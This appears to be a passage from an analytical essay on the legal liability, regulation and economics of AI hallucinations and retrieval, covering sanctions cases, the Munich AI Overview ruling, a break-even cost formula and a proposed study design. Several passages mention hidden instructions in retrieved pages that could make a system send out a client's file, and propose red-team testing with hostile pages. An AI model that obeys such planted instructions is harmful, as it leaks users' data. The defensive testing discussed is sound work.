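Court sanctions for a model's errors fall on the person who relied on it. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for the decisions, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

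In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. He had listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Many of the cases ended with a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, 116 record a professional sanction. The total can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings written with AI contain no errors or have errors that go unnoticed.

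Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict. Invented cases made up 53% of the errors, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Retrieval could prevent some of these more easily than others. Looking up each citation in a legal database would expose nearly all the invented cases, including those in *Mata*, and software could catch false quotations by comparing them with the text of the decision. Misdescriptions are harder to catch because someone has to understand the decision to see that the brief gets it wrong.

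In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a brief that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw. The brief contained errors despite CoCounsel's connection to that large database. The authorities it cited were real, but three quotations appeared in none of them. It also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel retrieved those decisions while drafting, so the errors could have come from the search or from how it processed the text it found.

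In other cases, the source of the error is even less clear. The ABA Journal describes a lawyer who traced false citations to an outline he made with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. In most of the American entries involving lawyers, the court didn't identify the tool.

False citations sometimes harm clients more than the lawyers who file them. In *Farris*, the lawyer lost his fee and his place on the case, and his client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. In a New York trademark dispute that the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) covers, the client lost by default judgment because its lawyer kept filing false citations. The court later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. He had found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself, and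 14 of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist.

These sanctions fell on lawyers and their clients. They affect the companies that made the tools only if customers then switch to something more reliable. People who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the American entries, probably put the least pressure on those companies because they may have little choice of tool. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on Willison's weblog (2025), blames the cost of lawyers for these litigants' dependence on free or cheap AI. The courts rarely recorded which tool people used, so the cases don't show that free tools make more errors than paid ones.

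### False claims in search summaries

Defamation law can make the provider pay for losses caused by a false answer. This matters most for the people and companies the answer describes, because they didn't choose the assistant and can't check its answer before others read it.

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that linked the publisher to subscription traps and invented phone calls. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The publisher and a related company complained that the overview had mixed them up with unrelated businesses. In May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims they had challenged, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court awarded no damages because this was an interim injunction.

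German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court treated the overview as Google's own content because it combined its sources into a new text and made claims that the cited pages didn't contain. The court also refused to make users responsible for checking the overview. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability on other legal grounds, and the parties in the Hamm case can appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

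More retrieval might not have prevented this error, because the system had already found and linked to pages when it attributed one company's conduct to another. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasoning that Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting their authors. At the earlier estimate of 0.2 cents per claim, automatically checking the eight claims in the first publisher's order would cost about 1.6 cents. The check would catch the error only if it detected that the source was about a different company.

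American courts have not yet gone as far. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over overviews stating that the state's attorney general had sued it. No government had ever sued the company, and customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a judge ruled that Google had tried too late to move the case to federal court, but did not decide whether Google was liable (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, which would make this another failure to follow the sources.

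In July 2026 a court also refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't find Google liable.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against attacks. The article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require retrieval, so a sufficiently accurate plain model could comply. A developer who adds retrieval has one more route of attack to defend against.

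High-risk uses include helping judges research and interpret the law. A private firm's assistant for paralegals would probably fall outside that category, even if it ran the same software. After an amendment in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices.

The Act does little to compensate people for errors. The Munich court held that the Act didn't apply to the publishers' claim, because it would only have given them a right to complain to a supervisory authority, on top of their rights under other laws.

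In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary profile for generative AI in 2024. It lists hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", among twelve risks, and suggests that organisations check sources and citations before release and during use. It includes advice for those who use retrieval, but no instruction to adopt it.

Rules for lawyers focus on checking by people. The Sixth Circuit holds that lawyers must verify every citation, whatever tool they use. The American Bar Association's ethics guidance allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text, but dropped the idea because existing rules already require accuracy, as its opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026)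 recounts. It then fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations. By contrast, a rule change mentioned in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Verifying that means looking them up, so these rules require some kind of search, but a person can do it after the model has finished.

American medical law comes close to regulating how a system presents its answers. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and other conditions are met. Retrieved guidelines could help meet the review condition. A simple program could also meet it without retrieval, by displaying its rules and the patient's data.

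### Four policies

A legislator could require retrieval for high-stakes questions. An inspector can easily confirm that a system searched, and the requirement would protect people whose losses are too small to sue over. Such a rule makes most sense where one official collection contains the answer, as with medical codes or court rules. Elsewhere, a provider could comply by running one search and ignoring the result. The Munich and Minnesota cases both involved systems that already retrieve, and requiring more retrieval would not make their answers follow the sources more closely. The law would also favour retrieval over other techniques, such as better training or abstention, that might prevent more errors for the same money.

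A maximum error rate lets each provider look for the cheapest way to meet it. The limit has to come with a minimum share of questions answered, or a system that always abstained would pass. The main difficulty is measuring the error rate. If a system makes no errors on n randomly chosen questions, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 answers without an error, and below 0.1% about 3,000. At ten minutes each, an expert would need 500 hours to check the 3,000 answers, and someone would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. The result would also apply only to questions like those in the test. Error limits therefore suit narrow, repeated tasks better than general assistants.

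Showing users whether the system searched for an answer takes almost no extra resources, since the software already has that information. A paralegal who learns that the search failed knows to open the rule book. But a "searched" label, like a citation, could make users trust an answer more even when it is no more accurate. A notice that the system found no source, or that its source is from 2005, seems safer because it gives users a specific reason to check.

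Liability raises b directly and leaves the choice of method to the provider, which knows its own costs best. After the Munich ruling, Google has a reason to compare its overviews with their sources even if no regulation requires it. Liability can also reach harms that no test anticipated. But most people with small losses never sue, as the Air Canada example suggests, and those with large losses may wait years for compensation. Liability could also make providers too cautious, so that an assistant refuses to repeat accurate warnings about a company that runs scams.

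Fixed compensation could help with the small losses. European airlines owe passengers set amounts for many long delays, and passengers do not have to prove individual loss. A similar rule for AI answers would be much harder to apply, because a false answer and someone's reliance on it are usually harder to prove than a late arrival. It might work for a company's statements about its own prices and refunds, because the company has the correct answer and a screenshot can prove what the chatbot told the customer.

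## When retrieval is worth its cost, and how to test it

Fixed compensation sets a price on a wrong answer, so an operator can calculate whether searching saves money. The inequality ΔL > x in the previous section included only the price of the search. A complete version would also include the cost of waiting for the answer and of attacks that retrieval makes possible.

### The break-even loss

Let e₀ be the share of answers that are wrong without retrieval, e₁ the share that are wrong with it, and L the loss from one wrong answer. For each answer, retrieval also adds c dollars of compute, d dollars of delay, and an average of h dollars of harm that a plain model would have avoided, such as harm from planted instructions. Retrieval pays when

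(e₀ − e₁)L > c + d + h

Dividing by the fall in the error rate gives the break-even loss, the cost of a wrong answer above which retrieval pays for itself:

L* = (c + d + h) / (e₀ − e₁)

Suppose retrieval adds 2 cents of compute per query and cuts errors from 10% to 4%, with no delay or attacks. It then breaks even if each error costs $0.02 / 0.06, or about $0.33.

Now suppose that one answer in 100,000 leads to a $10,000 loss because a hidden instruction makes the system send out a client's file. This adds an average of 10 cents per answer, five times the price of the compute, and raises the break-even loss to $0.12 / 0.06 = $2.00. Losses of $10,000 cost more than the 2 cents of compute per answer if they happen more than once in 500,000 answers. Operators may therefore save more by restricting what the system can read and do than by finding cheaper tokens.

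Delay can also cost more than compute. If a paralegal who earns $30 an hour waits five extra seconds, that costs about 4 cents. In the case without attacks, this would raise the break-even loss from $0.33 to $1.03.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a similar rule to compare models that reason at length with models that don't. On hard mathematics questions, the reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If delay is ignored, the paper's results suggest they were worth their price once an error cost more than $0.20 (the abstract gives $0.01). When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, that threshold was about $10. None of the models used retrieval, but the results show how much a break-even loss can depend on the price of time.

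### Trivia, refunds, deadlines and doses

The table applies the rule to four uses. The compute prices are the earlier estimates for Claude Opus 5.5, at 1.8 cents for a web search with five passages and 0.8 cents for five passages from the operator's own files. All other inputs are assumptions.

| Use | Wrong answers without → with retrieval | Compute | Delay | Rare harm | Break-even loss | Assumed loss |
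|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, from the web | 3% → 2% | 1.8¢ | 0 | 0 | $1.80 | $0.05 |
| Customer's refund question, from company policies | 30% → 5% | 0.8¢ | 1¢ | 0 | $0.07 | $10 |
| Deadline for a legal filing, from the web | 40% → 10% | 1.8¢ | 4.2¢ | 10¢ | $0.53 | $5,000 |
| Drug dose, from hospital guidelines | 3% → 1% | 0.8¢ | 5¢ | 10¢ | $7.90 | $1,000 |

Searching to answer trivia questions is a waste of money here, since an error would have to do 36 times as much harm as assumed to justify it. In the other three cases, the assumed loss is more than 100 times the break-even loss, so even large mistakes in the assumed costs would not change the decision.

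A mistake about the error rates could change the conclusion. If retrieval raised the share of wrong doses from 3% to 4%, it would add an average of $10 in losses per answer, and more if the stakes were higher. Some evidence suggests this could happen. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged answers to 200 patient and exam-style questions. Standard RAG reduced the accuracy of answers from both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B by up to 6%. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the models often used the irrelevant ones.

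Both models are old. Better retrieval, which filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the queries, improved Llama's score on one medical benchmark by 12%. A hospital should still test its own system before assuming that retrieval reduces errors.

Good estimates of the loss are also scarce. Zellinger and Thomson put the loss from a wrong medical diagnosis at "about $1,000", but their own calculation gives

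$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

The first figure is roughly the average malpractice payout, and the rest estimates the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. The result measures what errors cost doctors in payouts but leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is probably far too low for judging whether retrieval is worthwhile for everyone concerned.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

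Many tests report the share of claims that are wrong, while the rule above uses the share of answers. If an answer makes n claims and each has an independent chance q of being wrong, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Browsing reduced the share of wrong claims in GPT-5 thinking's biographies from 3.7% to 1.0%. The gain is larger when measured per biography. If each biography makes 20 claims and errors are independent, the share of biographies with an error falls from 53% to 18%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that confuses two people will get many claims wrong, so both shares are probably lower.

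The loss should be counted per biography or per false claim, depending on how errors do harm. If any error ruins the whole biography, a 2-cent search is worth its cost when a ruined biography costs more than about 6 cents. The search prevents an average of 0.54 false claims per biography, so if each false claim does separate harm, the search is worth its cost when a false claim costs more than about 4 cents.

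### Checking, abstaining and passing on the loss

An error does little harm if someone catches it in time. Let k₀ and k₁ be the shares of errors that people catch without and with retrieval. The benefit of retrieval is then

[e₀(1 − k₀) − e₁(1 − k₁)]L

In the first example, retrieval cuts errors from 10% to 4%. If the paralegal catches 90% of errors either way, the break-even loss rises tenfold, from $0.33 to $3.33. If she trusts the citations so much that she catches fewer than 75% of the errors in retrieved answers, more errors get past her than without retrieval, and retrieval does net harm even if it is free.

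Citations can also save time, which may be worth much more than the compute. A citation that saves the paralegal one minute of checking saves 50 cents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut their time by 30% with no measured drop in quality, while summaries alone didn't help. In the paper's own trial, people reviewing debt-collection cases worked faster and more accurately with an assistant that provided highlights and citations. These results support showing people the right passage, but they don't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the rest of the tool.

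Abstentions also cost money. If a₀ and a₁ are the shares of questions left unanswered without and with retrieval, and each abstention costs A dollars, we add (a₀ − a₁)A to the benefit of retrieval. Suppose a cautious model is wrong 2% of the time with or without retrieval, but retrieval cuts its abstentions from 30% to 10%. If each abstention takes two minutes of the paralegal's time, or $1, retrieval saves 20 cents per question even though it prevents no errors.

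However, search can make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised the average share of answerable questions that the models answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which they rightly abstained from 54.7% to 47.7%. With equal numbers of each kind, search does more harm than good if answering an unanswerable question is more than about 1.9 times as bad as failing to answer an answerable one correctly.

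An operator that bears only 2% of the loss from errors will search too little, because its break-even loss in the first example is $16.67 instead of $0.33. An operator that bears the full loss from errors but none of the loss from attacks can search too much, because it will search whenever an error costs more than $0.33, even though searching does net harm when an error costs less than $2.00.

### A test at equal cost

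The break-even rule compares retrieval only with a single plain answer. To settle the matter, a study would have to give the same model the same questions under four conditions of equal cost. With a budget of about 2.6 cents per answer on Claude Opus 5.5, they could be:

- **Memory:** three plain answers and a vote.
- **Longer reasoning:** one answer with about 900 extra tokens of reasoning.
- **Always retrieve:** one web search and five passages for every question.
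- **Retrieve when needed:** no search for some questions and several for others, within the same average budget.

The study should include a single answer from the model without retrieval as a cheaper baseline. The budget has to cover search fees, monitoring and deciding when to search. Repeating the study with one model that tends to guess and one that tends to abstain would also be useful, because retrieval helps them in different ways.

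The questions should come from real use, with the users' consent. Before seeing any answers, experts would estimate the loss from a wrong answer to each question. The average loss from errors is then

Σ wₛeₛLₛ

where wₛ is the share of traffic in severity group s, eₛ its error rate and Lₛ its loss per error. Suppose 99% of questions have a loss of 5 cents, 1% have a loss of $1,000, and the error rate is 5% in both groups. The serious questions then cause over 99% of the expected loss, but they would barely affect an ordinary accuracy score. Researchers should therefore sample far more of them than their share of traffic and correct for this in the average.

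To test the system against attacks, the researchers could add hostile pages to a private copy of the web, some with hidden instructions and others with plausible false facts. The system should have the same tools as the real product, and the attackers should be able to adapt to its defences.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to the four conditions and have them use the answers for realistic tasks, without knowing which answers are wrong. They would record how long people took, which errors they caught and their final decisions. The main result would be a total per answer that combines compute, waiting, checking, abstentions, uncaught errors and successful attacks. Publishing the analysis plan in advance, as Magesh and Surani did for their test of legal research tools, would stop anyone from choosing a more favourable measure afterwards.

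The results would strongly support defenders of retrieval if always retrieving had the lowest total cost, including the cost of attacks. They would strongly support critics if voting or longer reasoning did as well on the serious questions, or if attacks and uncaught errors cancelled out retrieval's gains. If retrieving only when needed were clearly best, both sides would be partly right, because retrieval would be worth the extra compute for only some questions.

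### How many answers the test needs

To tell an error rate p₀ from a lower one p₁, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

answers. The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Telling 10% from 4% takes only about 280 answers per condition, but telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, and telling 0.2% from 0.1% about 23,500.

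These figures are for one comparison. Four conditions make six pairs, and a standard correction for testing all six raises the number of questions needed from 2,300 to about 3,600. Using the same questions in every condition reduces the number needed, because questions that both systems get right no longer add noise. If retrieval corrected 1.2% of answers and made 0.2% wrong that had been right, about 1,100 questions would be enough for one comparison.

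Grading the answers would cost much more than generating them. Generating 9,200 answers (2,300 in each of four conditions) at 2.6 cents each would cost about $240, but experts would need more than 1,500 hours to grade them at ten minutes each. The sample of serious questions also has to be large enough on its own. If serious questions make up 1% of traffic, 2,300 questions drawn at random would include only about 23 of them.

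Measuring rare harms takes far larger samples. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300,000 trials without a harm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. These trials would cost about $8,000 in model and search fees, which is affordable if software can detect the harm. If one harm occurred, it would take about 474,000 trials in total to support the same limit.

Testing attacks separately can reduce the number of trials. If one answer in 1,000 draws on a hostile page, showing that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed puts the overall rate of successful attacks below 1 in 100,000 answers. That takes about 300 attacks, all of which must fail. But the overall rate also depends on how common attacks are, which can change quickly. The 300 attacks also have to be independent and typical of what real attackers would try, so 300 versions of one failed trick would prove very little.

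### What existing studies leave out

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) is the closest study to this design. It tested Qwen3 models on about 2,000 questions in each of seven settings, comparing answers from memory, answers with one or five passages, and answers from a system that retrieved only when the model seemed unsure. When each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, five passages raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on trivia from 54% to 84%. When retrieval meant searching 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, five passages lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68% to 62%, correcting 9% of its answers but turning 16% from right to wrong.

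They prove that choosing perfectly when to retrieve would beat the better of the two fixed policies by exactly the smaller of those two shares, here 9 points. Choosing by the model's own confidence gained only 1 point. It also added time, because the model had to answer from memory before the system could measure its confidence. At equal response time, selective retrieval still did better in three of the seven settings. All three were on Wikipedia, and in each it skipped most searches.

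Dong and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, so their study can't show whether longer reasoning would have been a better use of the time. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) tested a reasoning model that searched only when it became uncertain. On questions that combine several facts, it scored 71.2% with an average of 1.8 searches, compared with 65.4% and 3.4 searches for an earlier method. Both methods search, so this comparison doesn't measure how well a model could do by reasoning alone.

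Xie and colleagues found that search roughly doubled the cost per correct answer. This measure is a poor guide when errors are expensive. A system that is right 90% of the time for 1 cent has a lower cost per correct answer than one that is right 99% of the time for 2 cents. By the break-even rule, the second system is better whenever a wrong answer costs more than 11 cents.

Polat and colleagues' chemistry study shows that how missing answers are counted can matter a lot. When they gave models the correct formula in advance, only 0.3% of the formulas their software could read were wrong, but the software found no readable formula in 42% of the answers. If those count as failures, the failure rate is 43%, worse than the 25% for correcting only flagged errors. In 65% of the unreadable cases, the correct formula was somewhere in the text, so a person might well have found it.

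Gains from separate experiments also can't be added together. Levy and colleagues combined three search improvements that should together have raised a measure of search quality by 47%, but the gain was only 17%. Their standard system found better documents than a more elaborate one in collections of up to 15,000 documents, but worse ones in collections of 25,000 or more. The study therefore has to test complete systems on collections of realistic size.

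*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that is the nearest example of measuring whether retrieval saves people time. Law students did legal tasks with the retrieval-based tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of their work, and productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Vincent AI did not add hallucinations, while o1-preview improved the depth of the analysis. But the two products differ in many ways besides retrieval, so the trial can't show how much retrieval contributed.

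| Study | Same model with and without retrieval | Equal cost | Loss per error | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | No, but reports cost | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Polat and colleagues | Yes | No, but reports cost | No | No |
| Zellinger and Thomson | No retrieval | No, but prices it | Yes | Waiting only |
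| Schwarcz and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies included attacks. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to supply the missing evidence, because they have users' real questions and can measure how often retrieval returns hostile pages. But they also earn money from the systems under test, so outside experts should set the losses and grade the answers.
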